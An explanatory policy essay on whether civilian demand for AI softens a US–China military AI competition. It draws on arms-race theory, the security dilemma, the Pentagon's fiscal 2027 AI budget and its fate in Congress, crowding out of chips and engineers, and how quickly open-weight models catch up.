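# Does civilian demand for AI dampen a military AI race?

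## What the question asks, and what counts as an arms race

Artificial intelligence is mainly a civilian business. Private companies build most of the leading systems and sell them to businesses, software developers and households. *An Algorithmic Error Could Ignite a War* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, cites two analysts writing in the *National Interest*, an American foreign-policy magazine, who put the private sector's share of the most notable models of 2025 at more than 90 percent. Yet politicians, military officers and journalists often describe the United States and China as being in an AI arms race. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, issued a memorandum setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. In it he described the military's adoption of AI as a race fueled by commercial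 innovation.

Scholars disagree about how the civilian market for AI affects military competition. Some conclude that it makes the competition milder than an arms race. Others answer that armed forces want the technology regardless of who pays for it, and that civilian customers make it cheaper and better for the military. They disagree partly about facts, such as who hires the engineers and how fast a new technique spreads, and partly about the term "arms race", which has a fairly narrow meaning in scholarship and a very loose one in speeches.

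### A technology with civilian and military uses

A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses across most of the economy. Nuclear fission is dual-use because it drives both power stations and bombs, but it is not general-purpose because most industries have no use for it. AI is both dual-use and general-purpose. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and noted that critics of the comparison often argue mainly that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology and AI is not.

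Image recognition has both civilian and military uses. Phones use it to label photos, shops use it to identify products, and Project Maven, a US military program, uses it to analyze drone video. The political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that the underlying task of identifying and tagging images quickly is the same. He contrasted this with stealth technology, which has a fundamentally military purpose. Phone buyers have paid for a good deal of the work behind a drone analyst's software, but consumers don't buy radar-evading coatings, so a government that wants one has to pay for the research itself.

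General-purpose technologies also change military power by a slower route, through the economy. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the industrial revolution as an example. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, more than doubled their output per head, while Russia's rose by 7 percent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Scharre expects that the larger long-run advantages from AI may likewise come from its non-military uses. If he is right, a government could have strategic reasons to promote civilian AI, and the civilian market would be partly tied to the rivalry it might dampen.

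### What counts as an arms race

Scharre tested whether the term "arms race" fits AI by using a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace. An arms race involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations", and the growth must come from the pressure of their rivalry, not from unrelated domestic causes. Wallace also limited the term to states whose foreign and defense policies depend heavily on each other and whose capabilities are roughly comparable.

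He defined "abnormal" by how fast defense budgets grow. They have historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25. A budget doubles in about fourteen years at 5 percent growth, a little over seven at 10 percent, and about three at 25 percent. By this standard, a state that buys new technology and modernizes its forces at the ordinary pace is not in an arms race, even if it has a particular rival in mind.

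Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, constructed an index that requires both sides to arm at once. He smoothed each power's growth in arms spending over time and multiplied the two rates. The product is zero if one side's spending grows by 20 percent a year and the other's doesn't grow, but 100 if both grow by 10 percent. He applied the index to 99 serious disputes between major powers and found that 23 of the 28 that followed an arms race escalated to war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

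That result explains much of the interest in whether AI qualifies, but it is weaker than it looks. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) records substantial criticism of both the index and the choice of disputes. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), arms races do not reliably cause war, and the connection depends on the underlying rivalry, whether attack or defense has the advantage, and whether each side is reacting to the other. Wallace's thresholds are a poor guide to how worried anyone should be, though they are still a reasonable guide to what is abnormal.

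Scharre concluded that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions of comparable strength and interdependent policy, but not the one on spending. AI research made up about 0.7 percent of the US defense budget when he wrote, and he still put AI's share at roughly 1 percent in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

The first of two difficulties with this is that a small share can still grow quickly. If AI starts at 0.7 percent of a defense budget and doubles every year, while everything else in the budget grows by 5 percent, total growth stays below Wallace's 10 percent line for four years. By then AI takes up more than 8 percent of the budget. A race confined to AI could therefore be well under way before total growth reached that line. Scharre's figures make this unlikely for the years he covered, because the share hardly changed, but the small size of the share would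 not have been enough to show this.

The other difficulty matters more for the role of civilian demand. Scharre observed that including private investment would raise the totals but further weaken the case for an "arms" race, because most of that investment does not go into weapons. He is right by definition, but the civilian share of AI spending therefore can't show that military competition is mild, because civilian money would fall outside Wallace's test even if every AI company gave its models to the army for free.

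Other scholars set different thresholds, or none, and some count forces as well as budgets. Whether they count forces matters when weapons are cheap. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November 2026 that the United States had manufactured about 1,000 drones under the previous administration and now had a stockpile of about 500,000 (Hindustan Times, *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, 2026). Most of that change would be hard to find in a total defense budget. The change alone does not prove an arms race, since Michael presented it as a lesson from the war in Ukraine and a drone need not contain much AI, but it suggests that spending is a poor measure of competition in a technology whose price keeps falling.

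### Dangerous competition without an arms race

States can do each other a lot of harm without meeting Wallace's test. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted this with domestic life. Bars on a person's windows alarm only burglars, but Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, which could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Germany had reason to fear that navy whatever the British intended.

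One of Jervis's examples involves a railway, a technology with obvious civilian uses. A 1903 British army memorandum discussed whether to build one to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The author favored building the railway but did not mention that both sides might refrain. Jervis noted that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

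Jervis argued that the fear of being exploited, of holding back while the other side does not, drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive a rival's cheating can wait, but a more vulnerable one has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Leaders respond to how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Jervis also argued that the dilemma is weaker when pressing domestic concerns raise the opportunity cost of arms. If a country's engineers and factories have more valuable civilian work, arming means giving up more, and its leaders behave as though they were safer. This is probably the best theoretical support for the idea that a civilian boom could calm a military rivalry. But Jervis was writing about guns competing with other public needs, and he did not consider a case in which the civilian product was itself the military input.

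Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI much better than "arms race" does, and he named two dangers that can arise without any increase in spending. One is speed in battle. If one side lets machines make decisions because they are faster, the other may feel it has to do the same, and both end up with less control over a war than either wanted. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond to rivals whose machines made faster decisions, even bad ones.

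The other danger is that militaries cut corners on testing. Scharre illustrated it with the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a particular aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The program manager blamed a funding deadline. Scharre worries that fear of a rival would similarly lead militaries to cut back testing of AI systems, which are harder to test than aircraft, and that talk of an "AI arms race" adds to that fear.

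### The dampening argument and the military-interest case

The dampening argument is that civilian demand for AI weakens military competition over it. It starts from the premise that AI is not a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre both compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and Scharre quotes the researcher Heather Roff, who wrote that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". James Lewis, of the think tank CEPA, describes the making of AI as largely a business competition among dozens of firms, in which revenue and market share measure success better than any count of weapons. Justin Sherman, then a fellow at the think tank New America, objected in Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) to the assumption that one country's gain is the other's loss. He argued that American and Chinese developers relied on each other's money, factories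 and research, and that a better method of predicting cancer would help patients in both countries. He added in New America's *AI Competition Is Bigger Than the Military* (2019) that China's national plan for AI extended to education, pensions and the courts. Someone who accepts these premises could easily conclude that companies chasing customers will absorb much of the effort that might have gone into weapons, and will spread the results too widely for any army to keep them to itself.

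The military-interest case is the opposing claim that states pursue military AI whatever the market does, and that civilian progress helps them do it. AI and robotics researchers gave an early version in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which has more than 34,000 signatures. They wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable", because such weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or scarce raw materials and every significant military could mass-produce them. US defense officials have often described the competition in similar terms. In 2020 Will Roper, then the Air Force's chief buyer, warned of a "digital arms race with China", and Hegseth refers in his memorandum to "the AI arms race" as an established fact. In the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration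 Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* (2026), Michael promised that the department would match the speed of the American AI industry. The researchers wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, while the officials want to win the race, but both believe that armed forces will not leave the technology to civilians.

Both sides rely on some of the same facts. AI is cheap to copy and hard to monopolize, which is a reason for Horowitz to doubt that a military lead would last. The open letter cited the same facts as a reason to expect AI weapons everywhere. Both inferences are plausible, and they could both be true, since one is about the worth of a lead and the other is about the number of armed parties.

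The best-known critics of the phrase "arms race" do not endorse the whole dampening argument either. Horowitz opened his Foreign Policy essay *The Algorithms of August* (2018) by saying that an AI arms race was coming, though he expected many overlapping races instead of a single, exclusively military one. His longer article also allows for a future in which the most important military uses have no civilian counterpart, so that early adopters keep a larger advantage. Scharre denies that there is an arms race but spends most of his article on the dangers of military AI competition. Hatz found that scholars in the wider literature tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race but could include one in military applications.

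Officials' statements also need some discounting because, as Lewis points out, people usually declare an arms race to press for more spending, criticize whoever is in office, or win support for measures against a perceived danger. Not every official has accepted the phrase, though. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, said that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it. A Pentagon memorandum is therefore weak evidence that rivals are arming abnormally fast. It is much better evidence of haste, because a secretary's order to hurry is itself part of the behavior in dispute.

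### What civilian demand could dampen

An arms race can become milder in several ways, and civilian demand might affect each differently. Civilian demand could slow the growth of military spending, reduce the value of being ahead, or make states less fearful and hasty when they field new systems.

Wallace measured growth in military spending. Civilian demand for AI would slow that growth if companies outbid armed forces for engineers and chips, leaving less for governments to buy. The military would then end up with less AI. Civilian demand would also slow spending growth if armed forces could buy good commercial products off the shelf instead of paying for their own research, but then the military would get more AI for less money. A flat defense budget is therefore consistent with the military having either less AI or more.

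The value of being ahead, which scholars call a first-mover advantage, depends on how much a capability is worth and how long rivals go without it. A market that sells similar tools to everybody might shorten that time, but it would do little to reassure a government that expected even a short lead to be decisive. Jervis described a disagreement over how much a lead mattered in the case of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the American margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. In AI, the similar concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the possibility that it could arrive quickly risks setting off an intense security dilemma, because the state that had it might come to dominate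 all the others. Civilian funding for the research would matter little to a leader who believed that.

Fear and haste can rise even while spending stays flat and leads get shorter. When a lead lasts only a few months, the military that fields new systems fastest benefits most, so rapid commercial progress could increase the temptation to skip tests. In his memorandum, Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the degree to which an AI system does what its operators intend. The military may be slow to follow such orders. Ten months later, Michael said that the US military was still quite conservative about using AI to fight, and that it relied less on AI to choose targets than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other work led by people.

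## Does the civilian market draw money, chips and engineers away from militaries?

Civilian demand could slow a military AI race most directly by competing for scarce resources. AI engineers, advanced chips and electricity for data centers are in limited supply, and if companies with civilian customers pay more for them, armed forces may have to manage with less. Economists call this crowding out. It could dampen an arms race only if the civilian market is large relative to military spending and the military loses when the two compete. The civilian market is certainly large enough, but whether the military loses is much less clear. In 2026, Congress did more than any chip shortage to hold back the Pentagon's AI plans.

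### The two sums

Four American companies do much of the civilian spending on compute. According to *Follow the CAPEX*, a technology commentator's running tally (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Microsoft expected in October 2026 to make capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion that year. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

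Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion that the company invested in the third quarter. Alphabet, by contrast, told investors that the vast majority of its spending went into technical infrastructure to support AI, with about 65 percent of that going to servers and networking equipment and the rest to data centers.

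The military figures are much smaller. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $102.5 billion for what it calls next-generation technology and autonomy. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides this into $53.6 billion for drones and defenses against them, $46 billion for AI infrastructure, $2.4 billion for a largely classified program called AI-enabled deterrence, and $500 million for demonstration projects.

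The $46 billion is the part that most resembles what the four companies buy. It equals about 6 percent of their planned investment for 2026, or roughly what they spent every 20 days in the third quarter. The percentage overstates the military's relative spending, because the department describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment, while the companies' figure covers one year. The full $102.5 billion equals about 14 percent of the companies' planned investment for 2026.

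The administration's whole request for the Department of War, however, was $1.45 trillion, about twice what the four companies planned to invest. A government with that much money can afford to bid for chips. If it gets few, that is largely because it prefers ships, aircraft and missiles, or because its legislature will not approve the purchase.

### Why the 2020 and 2027 figures don't match

The $5 billion figure for 2020 covers only research and development, while most of the $102.5 billion figure for 2027 is for physical goods, so the two don't show that American military AI spending was about to grow twentyfold in seven years. The drone money includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned vehicles, $14.4 billion to defend against drones, and $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and thousands of modular containers. Another $4.3 billion is for personnel, exercises and upkeep. Only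 $4.5 billion is for the software and interfaces that let autonomous machines work together.

A second tally is closer to the 2020 estimate. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) puts the 2027 request for AI and related command systems at $58.5 billion. This includes the $46 billion for infrastructure, $6.8 billion for building AI into existing equipment and office work, $2.3 billion for two systems that help commanders find and engage targets (the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network), and $2.2 billion for research on AI techniques.

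The research line is the closest match in name to Bloomberg's 2020 figure, but it is less than half as large and only 0.15 percent of the $1.45 trillion request. Bloomberg may well have used a wider definition of research, so a fairer comparison might add the $6.8 billion for applied AI, bringing the total to $9 billion, or 0.6 percent of the request. Adding the two command systems brings it to $11.3 billion, or 0.8 percent. Counted this way, AI would take about the same share of the budget in 2027 as it did in 2020.

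The growth rate depends just as much on the choice. Over seven years, an increase from $5 billion to $9 billion is about 9 percent a year before inflation, while an increase to $58.5 billion is about 42 percent. The second rate is not a fair comparison, because the 2020 estimate covered only research. But leaving out data centers would also be a mistake, because AI systems need compute as much as they need research. The best reading is that AI research and software have kept roughly their old share of the American defense budget, while the administration has asked for a very large new investment in compute.

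### What Congress did with the request

As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not approved the $102.5 billion request. The administration had split its budget into $1.1 trillion of ordinary annual funding and $350 billion that it wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. All of the $102.5 billion was in the $350 billion package.

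The committees that write the annual defense bills left the package out. In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a $1.1 trillion bill with $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organization for drones and other autonomous systems, and $1.4 billion for a task force on defending against small drones, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The administration had wanted $54.6 billion for the group through reconciliation, according to *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026). The House committee called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill also contained none of the package's items.

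House Republicans then offered a smaller reconciliation plan, with $60 billion for defense. The House adopted it by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on a reconciliation plan before the midterm elections (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, 2026). The plan would have done little for AI. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) describes the $60 billion as largely for replenishing munitions and paying for current conflicts.

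The Senate Appropriations Committee went furthest, with a bill released in November that moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular funding. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, about 12 percent of what the administration wanted for its drone program. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill, lists $40.6 billion for new multi-year munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter, all of which the administration had requested through reconciliation. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else, so the committee can have moved at most that much of the $46 billion for AI infrastructure.

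By early December the package was very unlikely to pass. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, thought that Congress had run out of time for reconciliation and that the final defense total would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). On December 5, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, conceded that reconciliation was no longer a path to $1.5 trillion, although he still hoped to reach that total through "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion*). The House and Senate had not agreed on totals, and government funding was due to expire on December 11. Pentagon officials have acknowledged that some of the plans might have to wait until fiscal 2028.

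Little of this resembles crowding out by the civilian market. The legislators' stated objections were about cost and procedure. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time money gives manufacturers no steady signal to expand, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier round of reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress passed it. The war with Iran competed for the money more than any technology company did. Lackey (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the war was draining the accounts that pay for military AI software, though he works for a company that sells to the military.

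### Is the growth abnormal?

The result of Wallace's test for an arms race depends on what Congress decides about the Department of War's 2027 funding. That funding rose 17 percent, from $862 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1,009 billion in fiscal 2026. The change in 2027 could be anything from a large increase to a small cut.

| 2027 total | Growth over 2026 | Average yearly growth since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
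| $1.45 trillion (the full request) | 44 percent | 30 percent |
| $1.1 trillion (the committees' starting point) | 9 percent | 13 percent |
| $1.05 trillion (a fallback option) | 4 percent | 10 percent |
| $1 trillion (Coons's expectation) | −1 percent | 8 percent |

*Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) describes four options from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research group, and the $1.05 trillion figure is the lowest of them. The totals are only roughly comparable because some defense budgets include spending outside the Department of War. Wallace's thresholds account for inflation, but none of the rates do. Adjusting for inflation of about 3 percent a year would lower each rate by around three percentage points.

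The full request would easily exceed Wallace's 10 percent threshold. At $1.1 trillion, average growth since 2025 would be almost exactly 10 percent after inflation, and at $1 trillion it would be about 5 percent, which Wallace considered ordinary. The growth rate also depends heavily on how one counts the $151.5 billion of reconciliation money in the 2026 total. If half of it is counted in a later year, because the Pentagon was so slow to commit it, growth in 2026 falls from 17 percent to about 8 percent.

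China's figures are steadier. Beijing announced a 7.2 percent increase in its defense budget each year from 2023 to 2025, and single-digit increases every year from 2016 to 2025. Chinese prices hardly rose from 2023 to 2025, so growth after inflation was also about 7 percent. That is faster than Wallace's ordinary rate and slower than his threshold for an arms race. The official budget leaves out some military spending, and foreign estimates of the total are considerably higher, but the omission distorts the growth rate only if the omitted spending grows at a different pace from the rest.

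With military spending growing at 7 percent in China and 10 percent in the United States, Wallace's index is 70, compared with 100 for two states that both grow at 10 percent. If Congress settles on $1 trillion, the index is about 35. If the administration gets its full request, which seems unlikely, the index is close to 190. These rough estimates assume that China's growth rate does not change. They show that the case for an arms race in total spending rests almost entirely on growth in American spending, and mostly on money that Congress has refused to provide.

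Chinese spending on military AI is much harder to estimate, because the published budget has no line for it. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used procurement records from 2020 to estimate that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. This suggests that the two militaries' AI spending was of broadly similar size at the time, but the figures are only roughly comparable, because the American $5 billion was for research and the Chinese figure was for purchases. A single estimate also can't show whether Chinese spending was growing.

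Wallace also required that rivalry cause the growth, and the American evidence for this is mixed. The department's *Overview* lists deterring China among its main aims and introduces the plan for AI infrastructure with the words "To win the AI arms race". The Senate committee names China first among the adversaries that justify its bill. But when Hegseth defended the $1.5 trillion on December 5, he gave a longer list of reasons, including munitions stockpiles, the war in Iran, other conflicts, shipbuilding, drones and AI, according to Reuters' *Hegseth urges Congress to back Trump's $1.5 trillion defense request*. The $350 billion package would put $36 billion into a section mostly for repairs to barracks and other facilities. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), a set of slides for presenting the request, also promises hundreds of thousands of jobs, which is the sort of domestic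 motive Wallace wanted to exclude.

Even the AI infrastructure request has a rationale that doesn't depend on having a rival. The department says it now buys graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, in scattered clusters as needs arise, which is inefficient and too expensive to continue. A large organization with no enemies might also want to pool its computers. The rivalry with China probably explains much of the request's size and urgency, but the budget documents don't show how much.

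### How crowding out would work

In theory, civilian demand can crowd out military purchases of chips. Suppose that manufacturers can make only a fixed number of AI processors this year. If customers want more AI services, cloud companies expect to earn more from each processor and bid up the price. A company whose revenue grows with its computing capacity can raise its budget to match, or borrow, but a military has a sum fixed by its legislature and can't easily ask for more until the next budget. If prices rise by 25 percent, a military spending $46 billion on chips gets a fifth fewer of them.

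Companies also have an advantage in timing, because suppliers favor customers who commit early. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and had another $152 billion of obligations, mainly leases that had not yet begun. The Pentagon usually gets its money one year at a time, and often late. Fiscal 2027 began in October without an agreed defense budget. But even rich companies can face delays. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

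The military has more trouble getting engineers than chips, because it pays its members largely by rank. For 2027, the administration proposed raises of 5 to 7 percent, with the largest going to junior ranks, while the Senate committee proposed 3.6 percent for everyone. Such raises may help keep soldiers in uniform, but they do little to help the military compete with a company that can tailor its offer to a particular engineer. The military can hire contractors instead, but it then pays closer to the market rate.

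A military may also struggle to get a supplier's attention. Government contracts account for less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue. When a company like that has too few engineers to serve all its customers, it has a commercial reason to assign them to what its business customers want.

Data centers need a large and reliable supply of electricity, and, much as with chips, companies that sign long contracts for it leave less for later buyers. Alphabet's commitments include energy as well as equipment. The Pentagon's research request includes money for nuclear power at domestic bases, which would make them less dependent on the public grid. The department presents this as a way to improve resilience and does not mention competition with data centers.

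Crowding out may not keep military competition mild for long, because supply grows in response to demand. High prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories and students to study machine learning. In January 2026 the four companies were planning to invest about $640 billion, and by October they expected to invest at least $80 billion more. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices, but the companies also got more chips and buildings. Over several years, a civilian boom could leave the military with a much larger industry to buy from. Crowding out is therefore likely to be strongest early in a boom, before suppliers catch up.

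The civilian market would also draw less away from militaries if the boom ended. The four companies' combined free cash flow, meaning the cash left after investment, was $62 billion over the year to September 2026, 70 percent less than a year earlier. Three of them spent more cash in the third quarter than they brought in. If investors lost patience and the companies cut their orders, chip makers would have spare capacity and could be more eager to sell to the Pentagon.

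Crowding out would be clear if a military had money for AI but couldn't spend it because companies had already taken the chips or the staff. The American record of 2026 doesn't show this. The slow spending of earlier reconciliation funds is weak evidence of it, because those funds covered much more than AI and the Senate committee treated the delay as a weakness of one-time funding. Crowding out can't explain the missing $46 billion, because the Pentagon's largest AI purchase failed in Congress before any chip maker could turn it down. It may still happen on a smaller scale, especially with engineers.

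### What a state can do that a company can't

Governments can override the market. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can require companies to fill defense orders ahead of others. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property in an emergency. Governments have good reasons to use such powers sparingly, since using them angers suppliers and delays everyone else's orders. But the powers are easiest to justify in a crisis, when military restraint would matter most. This weakens the argument that civilian demand dampens a race, because civilian customers hold back the military least at such times.

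A state can also build its own compute, which is the purpose of the $46 billion plan the department calls its AI Arsenal. It would pay for government-owned supercomputers in protected data centers, regional centers near military headquarters, and containers of computing equipment for use in the field. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) put the cost of the data centers, supercomputers and processors at $29.5 billion. The military would still have to buy its chips from the same manufacturers as everyone else, but once it owned them, no company could outbid it for their use. The department also wants commercial capacity it could call on when its own ran short.

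The military share is small, but the total is so large that even a small share can support a large military effort. Five percent of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026 is about $36 billion, seven times what the Pentagon spent on AI research in 2020. If the military took over that much capacity, civilian customers would still have 95 percent. A military can also be dangerous without matching the companies, since it needs only enough compute for its own tasks and to keep up with a rival military that may face the same shortages.

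Crowding out could make a rivalry worse if it affects the two sides unequally. An American official who believes that Beijing can order engineers to work for its army, while Washington has to bid for them, will see a busy civilian market as a reason for alarm. The US administration asked for a 44 percent larger defense budget in the middle of the current boom, although a boom like this one should bring some calm if Jervis's point about opportunity costs applies. Hegseth argued on December 5 that only a bigger budget would draw companies into defense work, and that without the money "the companies will not invest".

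## Does commercial spread make a military lead worth less?

A military could get all the chips and engineers it wanted and still gain little from them if its rivals got the same capability through commercial markets a few months later. Its government would then have less reason to spend money on being first, so this version of the dampening argument could hold even if civilian demand never took chips away from the military.

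### Adoption capacity theory

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz applies adoption capacity theory, his general theory of how military innovations spread, to AI. The theory holds that the money and reorganization an innovation requires determine how fast other countries adopt it, and that the speed of adoption determines how long the first country to adopt it benefits.

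The money a state needs to adopt a technology depends partly on unit cost. An aircraft carrier costs so much that only wealthy and powerful countries have one, which protects their advantage. The money needed also depends on whether the technology has a commercial or a military origin. Companies have a reason to sell commercial technology abroad, and foreign companies have a reason to copy it. A state that wants a purely military technology has to steal it, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, or work it out from what it can observe.

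Reorganizing a military around a new technology is harder than buying the technology. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships, and it treated the carrier's planes mainly as spotters for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used the carrier as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers this way and failed. Leading militaries are especially prone to Britain's mistake because their senior officers owe their rank to the old way of fighting.

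AI doesn't fit the theory neatly. Training an advanced model takes a lot of expensive hardware, which slows its spread, but the finished model is software that people can copy. How much a military must reorganize depends on the use. A program that sorts drone video leaves every officer's job intact, but swarms of cheap drones that replace crewed aircraft would threaten the fighter pilots who run the US Air Force. Horowitz noted that the Air Force had been rather hesitant about drones. Some military uses of AI could therefore spread within months while others take decades.

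### Two scenarios for military AI

In Horowitz's first scenario, the algorithms that armies need closely resemble civilian ones. Companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could become leaders or fast followers, and their governments could draw on them. Competition would look more like the late 19th-century rivalry over steel, chemicals and electricity than the space race, which two governments ran for national purposes. Since nobody could stay ahead in quality for long, armed forces might compete in quantity instead. They would also compete in how they used the technology. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and airplanes, but Germany won the Battle of France because it had a better idea of how to combine them.

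In the second scenario, the most valuable military uses have no civilian counterpart. Horowitz's main example is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Even commercial image recognition needs extra protection in war because the enemy will try to hack or deceive it. Most countries would struggle to copy these military systems, so competition would be concentrated among powers such as the United States, China and Russia, and a power that failed to adapt would lose more than in the first scenario. Horowitz doubted that military AI would be as hard to copy as stealth technology, which he considered an outlier.

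Horowitz wrote in 2018 about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. The leading models of 2026 are general, so one model can write software, read documents and analyze images. This makes the first scenario more likely, since an army that obtains a commercial model gets a starting point for many military tools at once. The second scenario still applies to what the army must add itself, such as combat data and defenses against jamming.

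He expected the competition to continue in either scenario. In his view, if AI spreads slowly, states will hurry because they fear a lead they cannot copy. If it spreads quickly, they will feel they must race to keep up. In both cases they will find it hard to measure a rival's progress and will tend to assume the worst. His article thus offers more support for the claim that spread reduces a lead's value than for the claim that it makes states relax.

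### Railways

Railways are a good test because commerce spread them widely. Companies built dense networks for merchants who wanted to ship goods quickly, so no army could keep an advantage for long merely by having trains. Horowitz points out that by the middle of the 19th century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time.

The Prussian army was nevertheless the first to combine railways and the telegraph to move large forces fast. It defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. According to *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how electricity changed warfare, an efficient telegraph service contributed to Prussia's rapid mobilization in 1870. Prussia's lead in using the railway lasted long enough to win both wars, but it ended as other armies reorganized along similar lines.

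By 1914 all the continental powers planned to mobilize by rail, and their general staffs worried about differences of days in how fast each could do it. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before Russia could assemble its army. France lent Russia money for railways that would carry troops toward the German frontier, and German generals feared that within a few years Russia would mobilize too quickly for the plan to work. Some of them saw this as a reason to fight sooner. Such fears persisted even though all the powers had railways. The spread of railways had made the powers more equal, so a modest improvement by one seemed to threaten the others. Historians disagree about how much these fears contributed to the war.

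### How fast AI spreads now

Some AI models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. With a closed model, the company keeps the parameters and sells access. The delay before an open-weight model matches the best closed one is a rough measure of how long only a few companies control a capability.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as well on an index of AI performance. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and Kimi's was only 64 days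 when its parameters were released on November 4.

The lag has not shrunk steadily. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the American research group Epoch AI, it averaged about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Since Kimi is Chinese, Raschka's figure also suggests that China's best public model is about three months behind America's. American officials accuse Chinese companies of closing part of that gap by training on American models' output.

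The lag is longer in hacking, which has more direct military value than most of what these indexes measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and another Chinese model, and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US government's testing center, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models.

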